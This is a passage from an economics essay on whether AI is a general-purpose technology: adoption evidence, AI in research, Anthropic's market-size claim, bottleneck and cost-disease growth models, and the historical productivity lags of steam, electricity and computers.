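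Bresnahan was describing AI before coding agents became widespread, and they complicate his argument. Their success fits it in one respect, because programmers already did all their work on computers and could adopt agents without reorganising much. But less digital firms also need custom software for their transformation. If agents make it much cheaper, a hospital or a builders' merchant may be able to afford systems that it couldn't before. Bresnahan suggested that AI could also spread if software companies built it into the products that firms already buy. He compared this to the spread of the personal computer in the 1990s, when graphical interfaces let ordinary staff use complicated systems.

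So far there is little evidence from outside technology companies. According to Baily and colleagues, 31% of job advertisements in the US information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, compared with an average of 7% across all sectors. They also summarise case studies of the information, healthcare, finance and electricity industries, reporting experiments with AI in all four, but also regulatory barriers, skill shortages, high costs and some disappointing results.

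### Whether AI makes research more productive

AI could also be an invention in the method of invention, a tool that makes research more productive. Generative AI can fill in missing parts of a telescope image, find patterns of opinion in large collections of text, simulate parts of a drug's development and draft grant applications. Baily and colleagues find that, relative to their share of employment, scientists use Claude almost as heavily as people in computing and mathematical jobs do. About 60 public companies a quarter mention using AI in research during their conference calls. These figures show that researchers use AI, but not that they discover more with it. Baily and colleagues also cite a rise in AI patents, which is weaker evidence because it measures research into AI rather than research that AI has helped with.

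Mathematics provides more direct evidence. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and a computer keeps the best ones, made progress on the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with 496 in the largest set previously known. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires.

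These are discoveries as well as savings on routine work. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can often check the answer and nobody has to run a physical experiment. When researchers use a model to find a possible new drug, they still have to make it and test it on patients, and finding candidates faster does little to shorten a clinical trial.

Research on AI itself falls in between, since the experiments run on computers but can be expensive. AI's effect on this research is also hard to measure. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff about their use of its models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report that May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also criticised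 the report for overlooking the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research.

A research tool such as the microscope can be valuable without making discoveries on its own. But if people still have to supply the best ideas, research can't go much faster than people can come up with them, however quickly AI runs the experiments.

### Which criteria AI meets now

Frontier AI already meets the first two parts of the 1995 definition. It is useful in most kinds of work, if only for a small part of many jobs, and it keeps getting more capable and cheaper. The third part is that the technology prompts further invention. Frontier AI has done this a great deal in software, but in most other industries it is still only expected to. This is also still an expectation in research outside mathematics, where there is much better evidence that researchers use AI than that it leads to extra discoveries.

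Baily and colleagues are somewhat more confident. They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention, and "strong evidence" that it has the potential to be both. They therefore expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, but think its size and timing are very uncertain because of five headwinds:

1. Firms may not reorganise enough. Earlier AI systems worked best with teams and data that cut across departments, which many companies find hard to arrange.
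2. Complementary investment takes time. The foundations of modern computing were in place by the end of the 1940s, and the productivity surge came about fifty years later.
3. Companies may be building too many data centres and power plants. They can't reverse this spending if demand disappoints, and past overbuilding has done substantial economic damage.
4. AI may be less useful in science than it appears, if models learn rules of thumb and not the underlying laws. Researchers still disagree about which of the two they learn.
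5. The gains from machine learning and other recent information technology may be fading, so generative AI has to replace them before it can raise growth.

The fifth is easy to overlook because it would hide a real gain from generative AI. If the contribution of older digital technologies to annual productivity growth fell from 0.6 percentage points to 0.2, generative AI could add 0.4 points a year, a large effect for one technology, and the overall growth rate would be unchanged.

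## Whether the uses of AI have a ceiling

The uses of most technologies run out. A refrigerator keeps things cold, and once every kitchen, shop and hospital has one, there is little left for refrigerators to do. People who think AI is different usually reason as follows:

1. Most paid work is cognitive, meaning that people do it mainly by reading, writing, calculating, planning and deciding.
2. One kind of model can learn any cognitive task.
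3. The market for AI is therefore worth as much as the labour that now does this work.

The first premise is plausible for rich countries, especially if work is measured by total pay rather than by number of workers, because office jobs tend to pay more than manual ones. But many jobs mix the two kinds of work. Nurses, for example, read charts and lift patients.

The second premise is easier to believe than it was a few years ago. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026), two economists who doubt the most dramatic growth forecasts, accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding and expect this to continue. But "any cognitive task" is still an extrapolation from the tasks that models have learned so far.

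The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. AI might learn to do a task that nobody will pay much for. It might also do much valuable work while total output rises only a little, because other work limits how much can be produced. There could therefore be a ceiling on the tasks AI can do, on what people will pay for, or on the gain to total output.

### The $30 trillion market

A company's total addressable market is the yearly revenue it would earn if it captured all of the market it says it could serve. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its total addressable market was above $30 trillion. According to *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* (Dina, 2026), the company reached this figure by considering all the work that AI models could complete. It counted the value of human labour,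 while a software company would normally count what businesses spend on software.

The result is more than twelve times the combined yearly revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that it is also about a quarter of world GDP. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, its yearly revenue would be $68 billion, or about 0.2% of the market it described.

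The $30 trillion estimate must cover countries besides the United States, because it exceeds the pay of all American workers, including roofers and nurses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, puts labour's share of income at 60%. US GDP is about $32.5 trillion, so American workers earn about $19.5 trillion. If labour's share is similar worldwide, the world's workers earn about $72 trillion. The estimate is roughly 40% of that, which is not an absurd guess at how much of the world's pay goes to cognitive work.

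Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called it absurd because it nearly equals US GDP. Anthropic sells to customers around the world, though, which weakens the comparison. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, made a more useful criticism. He told Nolan that the reasoning makes sense for products that replace human work from start to finish, as coding agents arguably do, but that Anthropic's market share could easily come under pressure as companies adopt cheaper models built for their industries. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the figure as a mission statement and to forecast revenue from contracts and planned products. Small investors are more likely to take it literally.

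Other companies have made similar claims. When Uber went public in 2019, it claimed a market of $6 trillion by putting a value on every mile people travel by private car and public transport. WeWork, an office rental company, claimed $3 trillion in a share offering that it later abandoned, and SpaceX recently claimed $28.5 trillion. These examples show that a company can easily produce a very large number by defining its market broadly, but not that Anthropic's definition is wrong.

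Anthropic was more cautious about its near future in the prospectus it filed in October. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly, as its revenue base grows and the market matures.

### Work that AI can't do, or that people won't give it

Physical work limits how quickly and cheaply AI can spread more than it limits what AI could eventually do. A language model can tell a plumber which valve to replace, but it can't replace the valve. A robot might be able to, but someone has to build, deliver and maintain each robot, and it can only be in one place at a time, whereas another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Scarce physical inputs, which Moll and Imas mention, are a firmer limit because better software can't create more of some of them, such as land in central London.

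Legal responsibility is another limit. A model can check the design of a bridge, but the client wants an engineer who will sign it and can be sued if the bridge falls down. Suppose a design used to take 40 hours of drafting and 5 hours of checking by the engineer who signs it. If AI cuts the drafting to 1 hour, the total falls from 45 hours to 6. Further improvements in AI can save at most one more hour, unless the engineer trusts the drafts enough to check them less. The limit could also ease if lawmakers changed who has to sign, or if an AI company accepted the liability for a fee.

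Customers sometimes want a person rather than a machine. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet audiences still watch human champions. Moll and Imas call products whose value depends partly on who provides them "relational goods". It is hard to say how large this category is. Many patients would probably say they want a human doctor, but some might change their minds if the alternative were free and available at any hour.

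The last limit is reliability, because even small error rates matter in long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 54% of the time. The success rate is higher for many jobs, because models and their users catch some of the errors. But a firm that can't predict which answers are wrong has to keep paying someone to check them all.

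### What people will pay for

An AI company could not charge the full value of the labour it replaces, because customers have little reason to switch if AI costs as much as a worker. The price of the work has to fall, and total spending then depends on how much more of it people buy.

Suppose businesses pay $50 a page to translate a million pages a year, spending $50 million in total. AI then cuts the price to $1 a page. If businesses now translate 20 million pages a year, including manuals and emails they previously left untranslated, translation has risen twentyfold but spending on it has fallen to $20 million. Spending would match its old level only if they translated 50 million pages.

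The wage bill can also underestimate what people will spend on AI, so it isn't an upper limit. Some services hardly exist today because they would take too much labour, such as a lawyer who reads every contract a family signs or a tutor for every child. The wage bill leaves out this work because almost nobody is paid to do it now.

### Bottleneck tasks and Baumol's cost disease

A bottleneck task is one that AI does not speed up, so it limits the gain from speeding up the others. The engineer's five hours of checking are an example. Such tasks can also limit the gain across a whole economy, for a reason the economist William Baumol described in 1967.

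Suppose a factory worker makes ten toys an hour, a hairdresser gives two haircuts an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. Ignoring other costs, a toy costs $2 and a haircut costs $10. A family that buys ten toys and two haircuts spends half its money on each. Then the factory worker's output doubles, and so does her pay. The salon has to pay $40 an hour as well, or its staff will leave for the factory. A toy still costs $2, but a haircut now costs $20. If the family buys the same things as before, two-thirds of its spending goes to haircuts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The industries that improve fastest tend to shrink as a share of the economy, as agriculture has, and those that improve slowly come to dominate it. Further progress in making toys matters less for total output as a result.

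Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to AI. They start from a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which workers do some tasks and capital, such as machines and software, does the rest. If α is the share of tasks that capital does, weighted by importance, and technology in general improves at a rate g, then output per worker grows in the long run at:

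g / (1 − α)

If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.7% when capital does 40% of the tasks, 3.3% when it does 70%, and 10% when it does 90%. Growth rises with capital's share of tasks because an economy can use its output to build more capital but not more workers.

Under Zeira's model, growth and capital's share of income should both have kept rising, because firms have been automating work for at least 200 years. Instead, both were fairly constant for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this with the cost disease. Zeira's model assumes that people always spend the same share of their income on an automated task, however cheap it becomes. If they spend a smaller share as it gets cheaper, growth can stay steady and capital's share of income can remain well below 100%, even when nearly all tasks are automated. Whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve"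 then limits growth.

### A worked example

The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, people have to do the other half, and the elasticity between the two halves is 0.5. If AI's half becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, people then use only about 5% more of it relative to the rest, so they spend less on it. The formula for total output is:

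output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Here a is the amount of work done in AI's half and b the amount in the other half. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1. The same formula gives the average speed of a journey with two equal legs. A driver who covers the first leg instantly at most doubles her average speed, because the second leg takes as long as before.

If AI makes its half of the tasks free, a grows without limit and 0.5/a approaches zero. If the workers who used to do those tasks produce nothing else, b stays at 1 and output can at most double, to 1/0.5 = 2. If they all move to the remaining tasks, b rises to 2 and output can at most quadruple, to 1/0.25 = 4.

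The same calculation for other shares of tasks gives these upper limits:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if freed workers stay put | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last column assumes that freed workers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. An accountant who has to become a roofer may not be as good as existing roofers, so actual gains would probably fall between the two columns. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

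The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If it were zero, the two halves would be like left and right shoes, and making one half free would add nothing unless workers moved to the other. If it were 1 or more, output would have no upper limit even though people still had to do half the tasks. Agriculture's shrinking share of the economy suggests a value below 1, though that share has shrunk partly because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

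The example also shows why valuing AI's market at today's wages overstates its size. Suppose AI makes its half of the tasks 100 times cheaper rather than free, prices fall in line with costs, and the freed workers move to other tasks. Output rises 3.3 times and people use 18 times as much of what AI does, but AI's half falls from 50% of spending to 9%.

Bottlenecks are one reason someone can expect a great deal from AI but little effect on growth statistics in the near future. Charles Jones, who wrote the chapter with Aghion, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He nevertheless expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

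However, a limit on the level of output doesn't rule out very fast growth before reaching it. The table's 30% row allows output to double, and an economy that doubled in four years would grow by about 19% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research group Epoch AI reports that growth in its model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, which surprised the researchers. Growth above 30% required automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. How fast the economy could grow therefore depends on how quickly firms automate the tasks that AI can do, as well as on bottlenecks.

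### If AI could do everything

The table has no row for 100% because the formula gives no limit at that value. If no task needs a person, an economy can grow just by building more machines.

Suppose machines and software worth $100 billion can run, repair and copy themselves, and produce $40 billion of output a year. Their owners reinvest half of that output, and $5 billion of equipment wears out, so the stock grows by 15%, to $115 billion. The next year it produces $46 billion, and growth continues at 15% for as long as the owners reinvest at the same rate and materials don't run short. In today's economy this growth would not last, because each extra machine needs someone to work with it. Once every worker has enough equipment, more of it adds little.

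Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that growth could even accelerate. Doubling the number of workers and machines would by itself roughly double output, but twice as many people also have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once, so output should more than double. This has not led to runaway growth in modern economies, partly because richer families do not have more children. But an economy that produces more can afford to run more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none of them decisively rules out a tenfold increase in the growth rate, though such objections could still make it unlikely.

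The case also depends on AI doing every task that matters, including physical ones. But AI can't supply relational goods, which people value because they come from a person. If people keep wanting such goods, some human labour stays essential however capable AI becomes.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10% a year. They argue that it is extremely unlikely to go above that in the next 10 to 15 years, because five conditions would all have to hold:

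1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition fails if the cost disease applies, meaning that spending moves to messy jobs, relational goods or anything else that people want and AI can't fully produce.

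The third is less obvious, because economists often assume that someone will buy whatever an economy produces. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, explains how that assumption could fail. Very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumers would be left with a smaller share, which would shrink the market from which AI innovation has to earn its return. The machine economy described above has a mild form of this problem, since half of what it makes is more machines.

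The fifth condition can fail for the same reasons as the second. Aghion and colleagues show that research steps that are essential and hard to automate can prevent explosive growth. They also describe how AI could slow or even end growth. If AI helps firms take business from the inventors of new products, and research still needs people at some stage, investing in that human research becomes less worthwhile.

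Requiring all five conditions is probably too strict. The machine economy grew at 15% a year without any research, so the fifth seems necessary for growth that keeps accelerating but perhaps not for growth of 10%. The conditions are also connected. AI that could automate research would probably automate many other things quickly too, so it would be a mistake to guess a probability for each condition and multiply the five together.

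Moll and Imas are more persuasive when they suggest thinking about levels of income rather than growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Anyone who predicts growth like that should be able to say what people would buy.

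### What the extra output would be for

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, asks whether the uses of AI have a ceiling in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She observes that almost all economic studies of AI are about how much it could raise productivity, and few are about what the higher productivity would be for. In her view, economies grow by meeting human needs and wants, so a new capability adds to growth only if it solves a problem that people care about. Once people take the solution for granted, growth has to come from somewhere else.

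Coyle gives the example of a scribe in a fifteenth-century monastery. An illuminated manuscript took about two years, and all of Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. If the scribe had seen the press in 1450, he might have predicted that printing would become the main source of economic growth. Printing did change religion, science and literacy, but today it accounts for about 0.5% of UK GDP, compared with about 2% for electricity generation. Coyle expects AI's share to fall in the same way if it makes cognitive work cheap and abundant.

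These small shares are a poor measure of how much people benefit. A country that lost its electricity would lose far more than 2% of its output. Coyle accepts this. She calls such technologies both fundamental and unimportant, because the economy could not exist without them but they no longer drive its growth. Her argument counts much more against the idea that AI's market equals the wages of the people it replaces than against the idea that AI will be useful.

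It also doesn't show that people will run out of things to want. Coyle cites William Nordhaus's finding that an hour of comfortable reading light cost three hours of labour in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second's in the late twentieth. A person needs only so much light to read by, but cheap light also made it practical to light streets, stadiums and operating theatres. Few people have all the health, living space or free time they would like. AI could help with these, and Coyle thinks its potential for discovery in health, materials and energy is immense. But meeting these wants often depends on clinical trials, land or other people's time, which are likely bottlenecks.

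Coyle predicts that value will shift towards human relationships, trust and handmade things. If so, much of the extra income that AI creates would be spent on goods that AI can't supply. This prediction is the most speculative part of her argument, since people may like AI tutors and companions more than she expects.

### What "no clear ceiling" can mean

The claim that the uses of AI have no ceiling is reasonable if it means that nobody can name a cognitive task AI will never learn, and that cheaper and better models will keep making new uses worthwhile. This reflects what people know today, and a limit could still turn up.

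Even if the uses of AI have no ceiling, revenue from AI may grow more slowly than its use, because people may spend less on a service as it gets cheaper. Total output would also be limited as long as people still have to do some essential part of the work, unless other things can easily replace that part.

The uses of AI would appear to have a ceiling if models kept getting better and cheaper but people stopped finding more for them to do. A fall in AI's share of spending would not be enough to show one. Electricity accounts for only about 2% of the British economy, yet people are still finding new uses for it, including AI.

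## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to make workers more productive, despite having a very wide range of uses. People who expect large gains from AI often cite these delays to explain why productivity figures have barely moved. How well the comparison works depends on how economists measured the earlier gains and when they started counting.

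### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. It burned 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, compared with about 30 for the Newcomen engines that mines already used. Yet *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports that steam supplied only 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 horsepower in 1800, while water supplied 120,000. Steam caught up with water around 1830. By 1870 it supplied nine times as much power as water, but mines and cotton mills used almost half of it, and farms and most services hardly used any.

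Crafts used growth accounting to estimate steam's contribution to British productivity as the sum of two effects. The first is the growth of steam capital per worker multiplied by that capital's share of national income. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, railway capital per worker grew 5.9% a year and railway profits were 2.1% of GDP, so this effect contributed 0.12 percentage points a year.

The second effect is the saving from better technology. In constant prices, a horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. A saving of £3.90 on each of the 9.7 million horsepower in use comes to about £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

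Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the contributions to annual growth in labour productivity, in percentage points.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

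Steam added almost nothing to growth during the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Crafts's figures imply that British output per worker grew a little over 1% a year in the mid-19th century, so steam probably accounted for about a third of that growth at its peak.

Steam took a long time to raise productivity largely for technical reasons. Watt's engine ran at low pressure, and engineers later learned that high pressure saves a lot of coal but needs much better boilers. Cornish tin mines adopted high-pressure engines early because coal was expensive there. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed very steady power, so switching to high pressure did not pay until a better boiler arrived in the early 1840s. In a typical mill, a horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870. Early steamships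 had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo, and even in 1870 a steam voyage of more than about 3,500 miles didn't pay.

The economic historian Robert Fogel would have counted only the second effect, because the money invested in steam would otherwise have earned a normal return elsewhere. Counting only that effect halves the peak, to 0.21 points, but does not change its timing. Crafts's method also leaves out spillovers, such as any gains from the larger factories that steadier engines made possible. Crafts thinks these mostly came after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier.

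### Electricity in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the central shaft and belts. The shafts still turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor. In the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could then switch off a department that had no work.

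Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. A factory that spent 2% of its budget on fuel would therefore cut its total costs by at most half a percent, too little for most owners to justify rebuilding.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It was usually more expensive to install, because the motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity. A motor on a single machine has to meet that machine's peak demand, while a motor that drives a group only has to meet the group's average demand, plus a margin. But unit drive let manufacturers arrange machines in the order the work was done and move them later. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20% or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. Such reports came from early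 adopters and from people who sold motors, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

Firms needed different buildings to get the full benefit. Without heavy shafts hanging from the ceiling, a roof could be lighter and have skylights, and cranes could carry materials overhead. Factories could spread out on one storey, so work could flow from one end to the other. An owner with a sound multi-storey mill had little reason to abandon it, so unit drive spread mainly as firms built new plants. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts.

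Factories also depended on other industries. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and as late as 1928 a textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Cheap electricity from power companies also took time to arrive. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, they bought the electricity for 57% of it.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

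The best-known estimate of electricity's part in this comes from David (1990), *The Dynamo & the Computer*, which compared industries and found that the spread of motors that drove machines directly could statistically account for about half of the acceleration of five percentage points. Manufacturing was then roughly a quarter of the American economy, so this would have added about 0.6 points a year to national productivity growth. The association may not be causal, since an industry building new plants for other reasons would have installed more motors and might have become more productive anyway.

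The surge is much harder to see in figures for the whole economy. TFP rose 76% over the decade in manufacturing, but only 22% in the whole private economy and 14% in farming. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) cites estimates, adjusted for the quality of labour and capital, in which American TFP grew about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1929 and almost exactly as fast from 1929 to 1966.

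### Computers and the internet

Engineers built the first general-purpose electronic computers in the mid-1940s, and Intel introduced the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. When Robert Solow made his remark about the computer age in a 1987 New York Times book review, productivity was growing much more slowly than it had in the decades after the Second World War. Output per hour grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 and 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

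Computers were easy to see in 1987 but were still a small part of business equipment. David cites estimates that they provided 0.6% of the services firms got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. He compares the late 1980s with the start of the twentieth century, when few factories had switched to electricity.

Productivity growth then picked up. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) separated the effect of using information technology from the effect of making it more efficiently, and attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration between the first and second halves of the 1990s to the two combined. Crafts reproduces their 2002 update, which gives these contributions to annual growth in output per hour, in percentage points:

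| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Higher TFP in making information technology | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| More of other capital per hour worked | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| TFP elsewhere, including workforce skill | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

In the updated figures, information technology accounts for the entire acceleration. Its contribution rose by 0.92 points, from 0.87 to 1.79, while total growth rose by 0.89.

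The last component fell, which fits poorly with the comparison to electricity. If firms had reorganised around computers as factories did around motors, much of the gain should have appeared as TFP growth in the industries that used them. Instead, growth came from buying more computers and making them more efficiently. Reorganisation may still have mattered, because a firm that has learned to use computers has a reason to buy more of them. The estimates are also not adjusted for the economic boom of those years, when firms may have used their staff and equipment more fully.

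American output per hour rose by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, then by roughly half that until the pandemic, even though smartphones and cloud computing spread in those years. Growth also slowed sharply after electrification's best decade. David and Wright report that TFP growth in American manufacturing fell from 5.3% a year in the 1920s to about 2% between 1929 and 1937, a period that includes the Great Depression. But they also think that the changes of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Computers have so far brought no comparable second period of high growth.

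### How similar were electrification and computing?

Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the electric era, which they dated from around the time the Niagara Falls power station opened in 1894, with the information technology era, which they dated from 1971, when Intel introduced its microprocessor. Electricity spread more widely across industries, while information technology improved faster and its price fell much more steeply. Productivity growth slowed in the early years of both eras, but more severely after 1971.

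David found that electric motors and computers spread at similar speeds. Electric motors took about 25 years to go from 0.5% to 38% of the power used to drive factory machinery. He estimated that computers' share of the services from business equipment rose by nearly the same amount in the 18 years after 1979. But motors on individual machines mattered more for productivity than motors in general. The share of factory power from these individual motors rose 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, while the computer share rose 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997.

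The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen far too fast for electricity to be a useful guide. David replied that firms buy computing services, which include software, and that their price fell by only 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. By comparison, the price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. David also argued that bulkier software used up much of the extra processing power.

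This answers Triplett's claim that the comparison is worthless, but it doesn't show that computers had to follow electricity's path. David and Wright themselves warn that such close numerical matches are probably coincidences.

### The start date decides the length of the lag

Each technology has several plausible starting points. The table shows the number of years from three of them to the start of the period with the fastest productivity gains. That period began in about 1850 for steam in Britain, in 1919 for electricity in American factories and in 1995 for computers in the United States.

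| Technology | Early working device | Usual starting point | Later version that spread widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712: 138 years | Watt's patent, 1769: 81 years | Lancashire boiler, early 1840s: under 10 years |
| Electricity | Faraday's generator, 1831: 88 years | Edison's power station, 1882: 37 years | Niagara Falls power, 1895: 24 years |
| Computers | ENIAC, 1945: 50 years | Microprocessor, 1971: 24 years | IBM personal computer, 1981: 14 years |

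Measured from the dates in the first two columns, the lag shortens with each technology. Measured from the last column, it lengthens and then shortens, because a start date close to the surge removes most of the delay by definition. The dates in the middle column are also open to dispute. Watt improved an existing engine, as did the engineers who raised its pressure, and computers were in commercial use 20 years before the microprocessor.

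The length of the delay also depends on the end date chosen. In the accounts that Crafts reproduces, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. By that measure, computers were already having a large effect when Solow wrote, but slower growth elsewhere hid it. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of computers.

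The record supports a lag of roughly 25 to 80 years between a technology's usual starting point and its fastest productivity gains. Counting from the first computers instead of the microprocessor gives a lag of about 50 years, still within that range. The range is too wide to help much in dating the gains from AI. If AI's starting point was the success of deep learning around 2012, the fastest gains would begin between about 2037 and 2092. If it was the release of ChatGPT in 2022, they would begin ten years later. If it was the first neural networks of the 1950s, they could begin any time now.

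There are better reasons than the table to think that lags can shorten. Crafts attributes much of steam's delay to the primitive science of the time, since engineers had to develop high-pressure engines before physicists could explain why they worked so well. Countries that adopt a technology later can also copy the pioneers. David and Wright note that Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and that by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones.

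The national lag is also largely the time it takes for firms to adopt a technology, and the delay between adoption and gains within each firm is shorter. Agrawal and colleagues cite research in which the gains from information technology appeared several years after a firm invested. They also cite a study in which electronic medical records eventually lowered hospitals' costs, but only where there were enough local specialists. Hospitals without them still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption. If AI is easier to adopt than earlier technologies, the national lag could be much shorter, but probably no shorter than the time a typical firm needs to make AI work.

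### Other causes of the surges

American factories changed in several ways at once in the 1920s. More than a million European immigrants had arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the First World War and then new laws cut off this supply of workers. Hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and tried harder to keep their workers, and a growing number of high-school graduates could learn new routines quickly. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, and good investment conditions meant firms could afford new plants.

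David and Wright attribute the surge to both electricity and the new labour market. Each probably strengthened the other, since high wages give firms a reason to invest in better machinery and an electrified factory depends on reliable staff. This makes it hard to say how much productivity would have risen with only one of them.

British factories also electrified, and TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, still far below the American figure. Britain had lost export markets and was letting its apprenticeship system decline without replacing it. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* finds uneven gains across five countries, which also suggests that much depends on the economy that adopts the technology.

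### Generalising from successes

Economists study steam, electricity and computers because all three eventually raised productivity, and they rarely include technologies that disappointed in the comparison. David recalls that the atomic age began with promises of electricity too cheap to meter. Some 70 years later, nuclear power supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and economists don't credit it with a productivity surge.

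Suppose there are ten promising technologies, of which three bring large productivity gains after 40 years and seven never do. After 20 years, all ten look the same in the productivity statistics. Someone who has studied only the three successes will conclude that gains will follow, although each of the ten has a 30% chance of producing them. Early disappointment is compatible with later success but isn't evidence for it.

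In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong expects AI to bring real but delayed gains, as electricity and computers did. That forecast is reasonable if AI resembles those technologies in the ways that mattered, such as having many uses and getting cheaper. The length of past delays can't show whether it does, so the evidence has to come from AI itself.

The argument that new technologies raise productivity after a long delay has had one real test, with computers. David argued from 1989 that computers would probably raise productivity after a long transition, but warned that this was not guaranteed. Productivity growth did rise after 1995, although growth-accounting studies attribute the rise to the making and buying of computers rather than the reorganisation he had emphasised.

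## Why productivity gains can arrive late

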